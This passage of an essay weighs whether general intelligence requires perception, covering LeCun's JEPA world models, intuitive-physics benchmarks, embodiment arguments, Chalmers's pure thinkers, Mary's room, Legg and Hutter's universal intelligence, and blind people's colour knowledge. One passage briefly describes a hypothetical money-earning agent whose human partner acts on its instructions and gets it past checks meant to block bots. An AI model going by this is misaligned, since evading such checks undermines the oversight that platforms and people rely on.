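LeCun's second argument is about how machines learn and does not depend on counting bytes. In an interview with James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that he worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models succeeded with text. He hoped that a system trained to predict what happens next in a video would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. It surprised him that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text and that video was much harder.

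LeCun thinks the reason is that words are discrete. The next word in a sentence is uncertain, but there are only so many words, so a model can give each of them a probability. It cannot do this for the next frame of a video. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each pixel's three colour values, can take about $10^{362{,}500}$ different forms. Most of the detail that separates one frame from another, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, is also impossible to predict from earlier frames. A model trained to predict every pixel with a low average error will average the possible outcomes. If a ball might roll left or right, the model will predict a faint smear in both places. LeCun's early experiments with video produced blurry pictures of this kind.

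Today's video generators produce sharp pictures because they pick one plausible future instead of averaging over all of them. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun thinks this hides the problem, because the generator invents details it could not have predicted. His objection matters if the aim is to forecast what will happen, but less if the aim is for the model to learn how objects behave, since a generator might have to learn that to invent convincing details.

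LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. In the version that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe, training starts from a video $y$ and a copy $x$ with some blocks hidden. One network, the encoder $E$, turns the visible parts into vectors. Another, the predictor $P$, receives those vectors and a marker $\Delta$ for where the hidden blocks were, and predicts the vectors that the encoder would have produced for them. Training reduces the error

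$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1,$$

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vectors for the hidden blocks. Since the error involves only vectors, the encoder can leave out whatever cannot be predicted, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep what can, such as the path of a moving object. LeCun compares this with the gas law $PV = nRT$, which predicts pressure without tracking a single molecule.

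If the encoder gave every video the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but neither network would have learned anything. LeCun calls this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it by taking the correct answers from $\bar{E}$, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder. Training does not adjust $\bar{E}$ directly to reduce the error.

A JEPA becomes a world model in LeCun's sense once its predictor also takes an action as input and predicts the result of that action. The system can then plan by encoding the present scene and a picture of the goal, predicting the results of many sequences of actions, and choosing the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun contrasts this with a pure language model, which outputs one token after another without searching for the best outcome. He accepts, though, that developers now add search by having a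 model generate many candidate answers and a second network rate them.

None of this shows that intelligence requires sight. If LeCun is right, prediction in an abstract space is the right way to learn from any noisy measurements, including those from cameras. He lists financial data and readings from aircraft engines as other sources that a JEPA could model. He supports the further claim, that a system that never learns from such data cannot reason well, mostly by pointing to what language models still cannot do.

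### What models have learned by watching

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict the effects of a robot's movements. With this model, arms in two laboratories picked up and moved unfamiliar objects without training data from either laboratory or rewards for success. The researchers did have to supply pictures of the intermediate goals. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that plans by generating pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

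Researchers have tested whether such models understand everyday physics by adapting a method from infant psychology. Infants look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed V-JEPA, an earlier model, pairs of videos that differed in one impossible event. They used the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise and counted a pair as correct if the error was higher for the impossible video. V-JEPA was correct on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys test and on 66% and 62% in two other tests, while guessing would give 50% in each. Two multimodal language models of the time and a model that predicted pixels did little better than guessing. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours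 of video still beat chance on IntPhys.

These results seemed to strongly support LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, but they have not held up well. On IntPhys 2, a later test with more realistic scenes, people score 96.44%. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare models trained on very different amounts and kinds of video. One set of recordings came from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

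| Model | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from the children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Training on thousands of times more video made no useful difference, and neither did using video from a child's point of view. This is the most direct evidence that hours or bytes of video do not measure what a system learns about physics. Su and colleagues note that 472 hours is a small part of what a child sees, so more video of the same kind might still help. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on about a hundred times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it scored close to chance.

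The model's surprise may not even measure physical understanding. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. If prediction error reflected an understanding of solid objects, it would be higher when the ball fell through the platform or stopped in mid-air over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was instead higher when the ball stopped in either setting, so an ordinary landing on the platform produced more error than a ball passing through it. Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2, and it was 58% accurate. The model therefore contains a little information about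 physics, but its prediction error does not reliably reflect it.

Results on IntPhys 2 also don't support LeCun's claim that abstract prediction works better than generation. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal states of several models scored between roughly 55% and 68% on each part of the test for every model, and that video generators did about as well as models that learn abstract representations.

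*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduces a JEPA that learns from sight and sound together, and a test of everyday physics that requires both to pass. On tasks that involve matching a sight with the sound of the same event, the JEPA averaged 65.5% and Gemini-4 Argon, a multimodal language model from Google, averaged 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99%, depending on the task.

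On that test, a multimodal language model does as well as the kind of model LeCun recommends, and both do much worse than people. Because Gemini-4 Argon takes in more than text, its score does not show how well it would have done with text alone. None of these experiments tested whether a better grasp of physics improves a model's reasoning about other subjects, which would have to be true for the argument to apply to general intelligence.

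### Whether watching is enough

Su and colleagues suspect that passive video leaves out something important, because a child may learn physics by connecting her own movements with the effects she sees. Paolo and colleagues make the same point with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Two kittens in a carousel received the same visual input, but only the kitten that controlled the movement developed normal vision, so the input was not all that mattered. The experiment was about learning to see, though, so it is not evidence about learning to reason from text.

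Paolo and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires an embodied agent, one that acts, observes the results and keeps learning. They criticise language models for being static once trained, for learning correlations instead of causes, and for having no stake in whether their statements are true. They also think that only an embodied agent can learn affordances, which are the actions an object makes possible, such as sitting on a chair.

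But they define a body very broadly. Their examples include an intelligent router in a telecommunications network, which senses traffic, controls it and learns from the results. A purely virtual system can be embodied under this definition, and they expected that personal assistants based on language models might become embodied agents in a world of symbols. Their argument is therefore mainly for action and feedback, and it supports the need for perception only if messages from a network count as perception. Ma and Narayanan's imagined seller of code fixes would meet much of what this argument requires without a camera or limbs.

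Tan and Jaiswal mean something closer to an ordinary body, though they allow a simulated one. They accept that AI can match people at many intellectual tasks without a body, but deny that general intelligence can emerge that way. Their best argument is that even abstract planning has to take account of bodies. A robot cannot plan a route through a building without knowing whether the route is feasible, which depends on the robot's height and how much weight the floor can bear. This is true of plans for moving bodies, but a planner could read the robot's height and the floor's limit from a specification, as an architect does. However, nobody writes down every fact that might matter, and a robot in the building can look for the missing ones.

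They also argue that language cannot completely answer some questions. We ultimately know that a banana is ripe enough to eat because people have eaten bananas of that shade without harm. Someone needs a body to gain this knowledge, but whoever uses it does not. People know not to eat poisonous mushrooms, for example, without ever having eaten one.

Experts don't agree on a test for artificial general intelligence, so Tan and Jaiswal also expect most researchers to withhold the label until an AI system has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled surroundings. They may be right, but their prediction supports a version of the definition claim, on which coping with the physical world is part of being generally intelligent. It leaves open whether a system without a body could reason about every subject.

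### Einstein in the lift

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the narrower claim that AI cannot invent a new theory of the physical world without some form of physical experience. He uses general relativity as his test case. He distinguishes deduction, which derives what follows from premises, and induction, which finds general patterns in data, from abduction, which proposes a new hypothesis to explain something. He thinks language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from making the "jump" to a new physical principle.

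Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because nothing in the data suggested that a new theory was needed. A system that looked for errors in Newton's theory would have found almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body, equals inertial mass, which determines how hard the body is to accelerate. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.

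Einstein imagined what a physicist would experience in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When she lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates up to meet them, and to her they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would on Earth. From this he concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from this principle and Einstein's other assumptions, but that it could not have formed the principle itself because it has no sensations to simulate. He proposes giving AI systems interactive world models in which they can intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable, and observe the result.

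The example is less favourable to him than it looks. In Newton's theory, a body with inertial mass $m_i$ and gravitational mass $m_g$ falls with an acceleration $a$ given by

$$m_i a = m_g g,$$

so if the two masses are equal, $a = g$ for every body. In the accelerating box, every released body also seems to fall at one rate, simply because the floor is what accelerates. A system could therefore work out by algebra that the two situations look the same, without imagining how either one feels. What Newton's equations do not supply is Einstein's decision to treat this likeness as a basic principle instead of a coincidence. Zahavy replies, in effect, that the remembered feeling of gravity guided that decision by narrowing down the principles worth considering. It may have done. But every physicist since Newton had felt the same pull and had not drawn the conclusion, so the sensation was clearly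 not enough, and a single historical case cannot establish that it was necessary.

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and allows that something else may serve the purpose of physical experience in mathematics, so AI's record in mathematics does not show whether he is right. A direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1907, the year Einstein thought of the equivalence principle, and ask it to reconcile gravity with special relativity. If the model arrived at the principle, Zahavy would be wrong. Failure would be only weak evidence for him, since nearly every physicist alive in 1907 would have failed too.

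### What text-trained systems should fail to do

LeCun expects language models to keep doing well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and to do badly in the physical world, where most things are not. He repeated this in Seoul in October 2026, citing as evidence that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and no robot could do a task without being trained for it (IT Home, 2026, *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World*, in Chinese). Tan and Jaiswal predict that a system confined to language will not cope with everyday tasks in uncontrolled surroundings. Paolo and colleagues would expect such a system to misjudge causes and to miss what unfamiliar objects could be used for. Zahavy predicts that it will not originate a new principle of physics, and Brooks's view implies that its reasoning will fail outside tidy, narrow problems.

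Some of these failures would prove little. A text-only system cannot clear a table because it has no eyes or arms, and a brilliant engineer on the telephone could not clear it either. A more informative test would have the system direct someone who has both, in a kitchen that nobody has described in advance, to see whether its instructions work. Another test would give the same robot to a model trained mainly on text and to one trained mainly on video, and compare how many hours of practice each needed before it could load a dishwasher. That would test the claim about how efficiently each model learns, which is the strongest part of LeCun's case.

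LeCun's examples also depend on his definition of intelligence, which is the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence highly specialised for what helped our species survive. If he is right, a machine that cannot handle objects falls short of human-level intelligence by definition, but it might still reason as broadly as people do, or more broadly. The predictions about causes, unfamiliar uses and new physical principles are better tests of whether general intelligence requires perception, because a system can attempt all of them in text.

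## The argument that a system without senses could reason well

Since the eleventh century, philosophers have imagined thinkers that sense nothing. More recent arguments, which matter more for AI, concern systems that receive information only as text or other digital symbols.

### The floating man

Around 1027, the Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna (Ibn Sina) asked his readers to imagine coming into existence in an instant, fully formed and floating in air or empty space. You can see nothing, no current of air presses on your skin, and your limbs do not touch one another. Avicenna thought you would have no doubt that you exist, although you would not affirm that you had hands, a heart or a brain.

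Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, argue that Avicenna wanted to show only that a connection to a body is no part of the soul's essence, just as having three equal sides is no part of what makes something a triangle. A common objection is that the floating man might be his body without knowing it, just as someone can be sure that Cicero exists without being sure that Tully does, although they are the same man. This objection doesn't affect Chalmers's use of the story, which requires only a man who thinks about himself while sensing nothing. Such a man could be entirely a body.

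But the floating man is an imperfect example, as Chalmers points out. His eyes and skin work but have nothing to detect, so the story shows at most that someone can think without using his senses. He may also feel his body from the inside or form mental images. Gallagher (2023), in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, explains how hard it would be to remove feelings from inside the body in a real person. People in sensory deprivation experiments feel their heartbeat and breathing more strongly, and people given an anaesthetic that blocks the nerves in an arm sometimes feel a phantom arm. Gallagher also suggests that these feelings may help to produce the sense that an experience is one's own. If they do, a man without them might lack the self-awareness that Avicenna takes for granted.

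The man also never had to learn anything, because Avicenna has him created mature and rational. Gallagher describes a related example in which Avicenna imagines another person created this way, who has never met another human being. This person can doubt a commonly accepted moral rule but not a self-evident truth of logic. Both examples concern what a fully developed mind could do, so they have no bearing on whether a mind could develop without senses.

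### From a conceivable thinker to a possible one

Chalmers's pure thinkers have never been able to sense anything, unlike the floating man, who has eyes but does not use them. They cannot form mental images either. Chalmers mentions a near example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, in which an AI system gradually wakes up and starts to think. For simplicity, he first imagines a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

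His argument that such a system is possible has three steps:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least on first appearances.
2. Whatever is conceivable on first appearances is possible, unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think that it is not really conceivable or that its being conceivable does not make it possible.
3. There is no convincing defeater for pure thinkers.

The exception in the second step is essential. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof can conceive of a largest prime number, but there can't be one, and the proof is the defeater. For pure thinkers, the defeater that worries Chalmers most is a hidden essence. Before chemists found out what water is, people could conceive of water that was not H₂O. Scientists might likewise discover that all human thinking consists of some underlying process that needs senses. A machine without senses would then be doing something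 that merely resembled thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

He gives two replies. The first is that the concept of thinking is not tied so closely to humans, so a Martian with a very different inner life could still think. The second is that schminking would be about as good as thinking. The second reply is more useful here, because a machine that reached a correct proof by schminking would still have proved the theorem.

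Chalmers then considers whether any of five theories of the mind shows that thought has a hidden essence that requires senses. Each theory has a weak form, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong form, which applies to all thoughts. Only a strong form would rule out pure thinkers, which can think but have no senses.

Concept empiricism is the view of Barsalou and Prinz that concepts have sensory parts. Chalmers accepts this for "red" but finds it much less plausible for "two". Externalism is the view that thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings, as thoughts about water do in Putnam's Twin Earth story. Tyler Burge extended this to "two" for people who rely on other speakers to fix the word's meaning. But someone who didn't rely on other speakers could apparently still think that two plus two is four.

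According to the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers defended with Andy Clark, tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking. Their argument compares what happens in the notebook with what happens in the head, so it assumes that some thinking takes place entirely in the head. Embodied and enactive theories treat the body, or its movement, as part of thinking. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may require mental action but doubts that it requires the ability to move.

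Chalmers is right that none of these theories gets from the claim that some thought depends on the senses to the claim that all thought does. However, the evidence for the weak forms comes from humans, who all have senses, so it could not have shown what thinkers without senses are like. Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive and accepts that a hidden essence might still be found. He has shown that people who say pure thinkers are impossible need to give a reason, and that the usual reasons are too weak.

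Whether anyone could build a pure thinker is a separate question. Avicenna did not have to answer it, because God creates the floating man, and Adamson and Benevich note that a God who can do anything logically possible can make whatever is conceivable real. Engineers, however, have to find a method. A simple program could start from the axioms of arithmetic and list everything that follows from them. With no input, it would eventually print a proof that there are infinitely many primes. But it would print an enormous number of worthless results first, and few people would say it was thinking. A useful pure thinker would need a way to judge which results are worth pursuing. It could learn some of this from its own attempts, as NanoProof partly did, but its designers would have to supply the rest.

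### What a pure thinker could think about

According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am", because the concepts of self, thinking and inference don't seem to depend on the senses. It could also have the concepts of logic and arithmetic, along with general ones such as object, part, cause, law, chance and truth. With these it could form hypotheses about the outside world, such as that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that three unknown quantities obey a certain law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of how they follow one another.

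A system without senses could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "loud" means, what dancing is, or how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers is less sure about space. A pure thinker could master the mathematics of space, but he suspects that part of the ordinary concept comes from perceiving things laid out around us. Time may be easier, since a pure thinker could notice that its thoughts come one after another. It could not think "that cup", because it never perceives a cup to single out. It also could not think about water as we do, only about whatever stuff fits a certain description.

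Chalmers concludes that pure thinkers would be largely "structuralist", meaning that they could grasp how things are related but not what they are like. For example, a pure thinker could conceive of a three-dimensional space of qualities in which one quality lies between two others, as orange lies between red and yellow, but it would have no idea how any of these qualities looked.

A system with no senses and no language input would be a poor model of general intelligence. It could reason about arithmetic and logic, but it would know no history, biology or law, and it could only guess at what exists outside it. It matters as a possible counterexample to the claim that nothing can think without senses. To get a system that could reason well across many subjects, Chalmers has to add language as a source of information.

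He calls the result a "pure thinker/talker". It understands and produces language, but it receives text through a digital channel instead of eyes or ears. When it receives a sentence, it knows at least that it has received those words. After many sentences, it can notice patterns and form theories about the world that produces them. It can learn mathematical results, scientific laws and historical facts from what people tell it. It can also think about particular things by relying on how other people refer to them. If someone says "that person is hungry", it can think about that person too, without having seen them. So language gives it most of what the pure thinker lacked. It would still not fully understand "red" or bodily skills, and perhaps not space.

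The thinker/talker, like Izzy in his sensory deprivation chamber, is assumed to have mastered language. Chalmers argues that such a being is possible, and that if it exists, its lack of senses does not prevent it from understanding. He does not argue that today's language models are thinker/talkers.

### Mary's room

How much it matters that a thinker doesn't fully grasp "red" depends on whether this affects its answers. Chalmers approaches this question through a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary, a brilliant scientist, is confined to a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say that the sky is blue. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns something.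 Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, but many philosophers dispute this.

Chalmers argues that even in her room, Mary can answer many questions about red. If she is an ordinary human being, seeing the tomato may help her with questions she used to find difficult. But if she is an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that seeing it lets her answer any question she couldn't answer before. She has gained an experience and a fuller concept of red, and at most she may now answer faster.

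The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes characters like Mary from earlier thought experiments. In 1925, C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose but not what ammonia smells like. In 1958, Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian that is closer to a language model. It feels no compassion or piety but can predict everything people do and say at a ceremony for the war dead.

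The encyclopedia also describes Martine Nida-Rümelin's case of Marianna, who, like Mary, grows up without seeing colours. Marianna then sees abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but not the sky or anything else whose colour she has read about. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and asks which one matches the sky. She cannot tell, even though she now knows how all four colours look. Mary can say that the sky is blue, although she has never seen a colour.

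Someone can therefore have an experience without being able to answer questions about it, or answer the questions without having had the experience. If someone handed Mary the slides on her first day outside, she could not tell which one was blue just by looking, although an ideal Mary might manage it with instruments or clever inference. Nobody could put this question to her in words alone, because it depends on a sample of the colour. In the 2023 debate, Chalmers similarly said that language models arguably need sensory grounding for some kinds of understanding, but not to perform well enough on cognitive tasks.

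Mary is an imperfect comparison for a text-only model because she can see and lacks only the experience of color. The story also grants her every physical fact, whereas a language model gets only the facts that people wrote down and has to infer the rest. Her case shows that lacking an experience does not necessarily prevent someone from answering questions about it, but how many questions a real text-only system would fail to answer is an empirical matter.

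### Intelligence as reward across environments

A precise definition of intelligence might settle whether senses are part of it. Legg and Hutter (2007) give the best-known mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that applied to people, dogs, flies, robots and disembodied systems such as chatbots, so they avoided tying it to any particular senses.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. On each turn the environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action $a$. This produces a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$ The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent's intelligence is

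$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
- $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
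- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.

An agent scores well by earning rewards in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

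Nothing in Legg and Hutter's formula requires vision or sound. An observation is a symbol from a finite set, and sentences and image files are both sequences of symbols. In one of their examples, the observation is "cold", "warm" or "hot", and in another it is the number of coins that landed heads up. In a third, the observation is always empty, and the agent has to learn from rewards alone to alternate between going up and down. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might score lower than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for data from human sense organs.

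Legg and Hutter use "perception" as a label for everything the environment sends the agent, including the reward as well as the observation. Few people would say that an agent perceives the world because it receives the number 0.3, so intelligence requires perception here only in the sense that the agent needs information. An agent that received none could not tell one environment from another and would have to follow the same plan in all of them. It might collect some rewards by luck, but it would do worse than an agent that could adapt.

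Legg and Hutter's formula does not support the case for a pure thinker, which has neither inputs nor outputs. They write that the intelligence of an agent that did not pursue any goal by interacting with its environment would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their definition does support the case for a system that receives text, because a text channel counts as an input just as a camera does.

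Someone might reply that a system with a text channel already has a sense. Chalmers points out that software can write out an image file as text, and that a powerful enough text-only model might process that text almost as well as a multimodal model processes the image. He is tentatively inclined to count this as a sort of sensing. But if every useful input is perception, the claim that intelligence requires perception becomes nearly trivial and gives no reason to prefer cameras to text.

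The weights are a more serious problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. An environment of complexity 10 has $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, times the weight of one with complexity 100. If a computer could simulate a kitchen as a robot's camera shows it, that kitchen is one of the environments in $E$, and an agent with a perfect score would have to cope with it. But the simulation program would be far longer than 100 bits, so an agent could fail in that kitchen every time and lose almost none of its score. Anyone who thinks, as LeCun does, that coping with messy physical surroundings is central to intelligence will reject these weights.

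The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. On a computer with a built-in kitchen simulator, the kitchen would have a very short program and so a large weight. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that a suitable choice can make any agent optimal. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change with the reference computer, though they expect the choice among simple computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Their definition therefore shows that one can define general intelligence without mentioning senses, but it cannot show that tasks involving the physical world deserve little weight, because Legg and Hutter chose the weighting.

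Bennett also objects to the idea of AI as a mind made of software, which he calls "computational dualism". If $f_1$ is an AI program, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the surroundings, including the people who judge the result, then the program's success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Changing the hardware or the surroundings can therefore turn success into failure while the program stays the same. Bennett concludes that it is pointless to call a program on its own intelligent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related criticism of AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI is a "Cartesian dualist", since it acts on its environment from outside and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. A real AI system, however, runs on a machine that someone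 can damage or reprogram.

These are good reasons to consider the whole system and not just its software. But a text-only model on a server also has hardware and surroundings, so they don't support giving it eyes.

### Grounding in a digital environment

Ma and Narayanan take a position between Chalmers and the advocates of embodiment. They argue that intelligence needs grounding and interaction, but that a digital environment can provide both. Their definition of grounding requires a consistent, causal link between a symbol and something outside the system of symbols. Computers contain many things that symbols could be linked to in this way. Whether a file exists, a program crashes or a payment arrives doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

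They make the argument separately for each of the four properties by which they define intelligence:

- **Motivation.** An agent has to rank some situations above others, and patterns among symbols do not supply a ranking. Living things get theirs from the need to survive. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one very difficult, long-lasting goal, and they think a sufficiently complex digital goal could take its place.
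- **Prediction.** This needs no grounding at all, they argue, because language models predict text well from its statistics alone.
- **Understanding causes.** An agent has to act and observe what changes. A programming agent, for instance, can delete a line of code, run the tests again and find out whether that line caused the failure.
- **Learning from experience.** An agent needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a method for getting more of the good ones. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing and learning from the results.

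Their money-earning agent is meant to have all four. Besides selling code fixes, it may process data for customers or build small software tools and charge for them. A cooperative human sets the goal, transfers money, verifies identities and gets the agent past checks meant to block bots. The human may act only on the agent's instructions and contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan assume that computation costs practically nothing and think an optimal version of this agent could handle tasks of any complexity as well as its human partner.

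Unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, which only overheard messages until it cut the cable, the agent can try things and find out whether they work. If it misunderstands what a customer means by "refund", it loses money, and it can correct the mistake without seeing anything.

But this kind of grounding works best for digital things. The agent can open, copy and delete a file, so its word "file" connects directly to files. If it runs an online shop that sells coconuts, it can learn their price, their shipping weight and what customers complain about, but everything it knows about a coconut has come through a person or a measuring instrument. It also depends on its partner's eyes whenever a bot check involves a picture. A company director relies on other people's eyes too, so this dependence does not make the agent unintelligent, but it does mean that the agent is not an example of intelligence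 in a world without perception.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion is about bodies. They define an agent as something that can sense its environment and act on it, and they count digital signals as sensing. When they answer the objection that digital environments carry too little information, they rely partly on sights and sounds. They cite the sampling theorem, under which a continuous signal can be recorded without loss by sampling it at a rate at least twice its highest frequency. For sounds up to 20,000 hertz, roughly the limit of human hearing, that rate is 40,000 samples a second. They also suggest combining text with other kinds of input. These replies defend an agent without a body by giving it something like eyes and ears, so they do not support the case for a system that has only text.

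Their argument also depends heavily on how they define intelligence. They derived the four properties from five established definitions, arguing that any agent with all four would satisfy each of the five. If so, and if an agent can have all four without a body, then intelligence does not require a body. However, none of the four properties requires an agent to handle a wide range of tasks. A Go program has a goal, predicts its opponent's replies, learns which moves lead to wins and improves with experience. It has at least a limited form of each property, but by Legg and Hutter's measure it would score about as badly as Deep Blue. So even if the four properties are enough for some kind of intelligence, they are not enough for general intelligence.

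Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence requires grounding also has a gap. They argue that three of the four properties need grounding and that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. But even if the four properties are sufficient for intelligence, they may not be necessary. A system might be intelligent because of some other ability that needs no grounding, perhaps the pure thinker's ability to reason about arithmetic. Ma and Narayanan would presumably deny that the pure thinker is intelligent, since it cannot interact with anything, whereas Chalmers would say that it thinks.

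Their conclusion about physical intuition follows most directly from their definition of intelligence. They define intelligence as mastery over one's environment, and they infer that an agent in a digital environment does not need to know how objects fall or break. By the same reasoning, one could make almost any ability unnecessary by choosing an environment that doesn't require it. An agent in an environment without numbers, for example, would not need arithmetic.

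Their claims about causes and learning do not follow from the definition in this way and could turn out to be false. Experience with files, tests and payments might teach an agent about cause and effect in general, or only about how software behaves. Researchers could test this by giving such an agent written problems about machines, illnesses or crops and checking whether it reasons about their causes better than a model that has only read about them.

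## What people who lack a sense, or lack language, can do

People born blind are in a similar position to Mary, the imaginary scientist in the black-and-white room. They have never seen a colour, and know about colours only what others have told them and what they have worked out. Because they grew up without sight, what they know is evidence about the learning claim, which says that a system must sense to become generally intelligent by learning.

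### Understanding colour without seeing it

Blind children understand from early on that physical objects have colours and that only eyes can detect them. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) present this as evidence against John Locke's view that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow and still think "yellow" referred to their texture. Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that the colours form a circle, according to Banks and colleagues.

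Someone could pick up facts like these from conversation without understanding much about colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested for deeper understanding in a later study, described in the National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021). They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people what colour various things are, and how likely two things of the same kind are to be the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow, but they judged, as the sighted participants did, that two bananas are more likely to match than two cars. This is because a banana's colour depends on the kind of plant it grows on, while people choose the colour of a car. The blind participants also gave coherent explanations of where colours come from.

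The two groups also made similar judgements about objects the researchers had invented. Nobody could have told the blind participants what colour those objects were, so they must have reasoned from a general idea of how things come to have colours.

### Where knowledge of appearance falls short

Blind people know less than sighted people do about how particular animals look. In a 2019 study by Kim and colleagues, 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, read the names of 30 animals in Braille or print and sorted them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The table shows how closely individuals' piles matched those of the sighted group, as a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. The last column is an index of how consistently sighted people described each feature in words.

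| Feature | Sighted individuals | Blind individuals | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Sighted people put white animals (polar bear, sheep, swan) in one pile and pink ones (pig, flamingo) in another, but blind people did not make these piles. Blind people also distinguished fewer sizes and heights. When they put 13 animals in order of size, they agreed with a ranking by a separate group of sighted people about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. For height, the figures were 30% and 62%.

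Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest of the three features to put into words, which suggests that they don't learn about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, they judge that bats have skin like a mammal's and a shape like a bird's. This works for shape and texture, which tend to be similar within a kind of animal, but not for colour, since a polar bear and a swan have little in common except being white. It can also go wrong for texture. Only sighted people grouped the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig, and someone who reasons that mammals have fur would miss that group.

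Blind people lack facts here that they could not have worked out from anything else they knew, but their reasoning about animals isn't obviously worse. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people also disagree about which birds are similar. Sighted adults in industrialised societies rely heavily on appearance, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on how animals behave and where they fit in an ecosystem.

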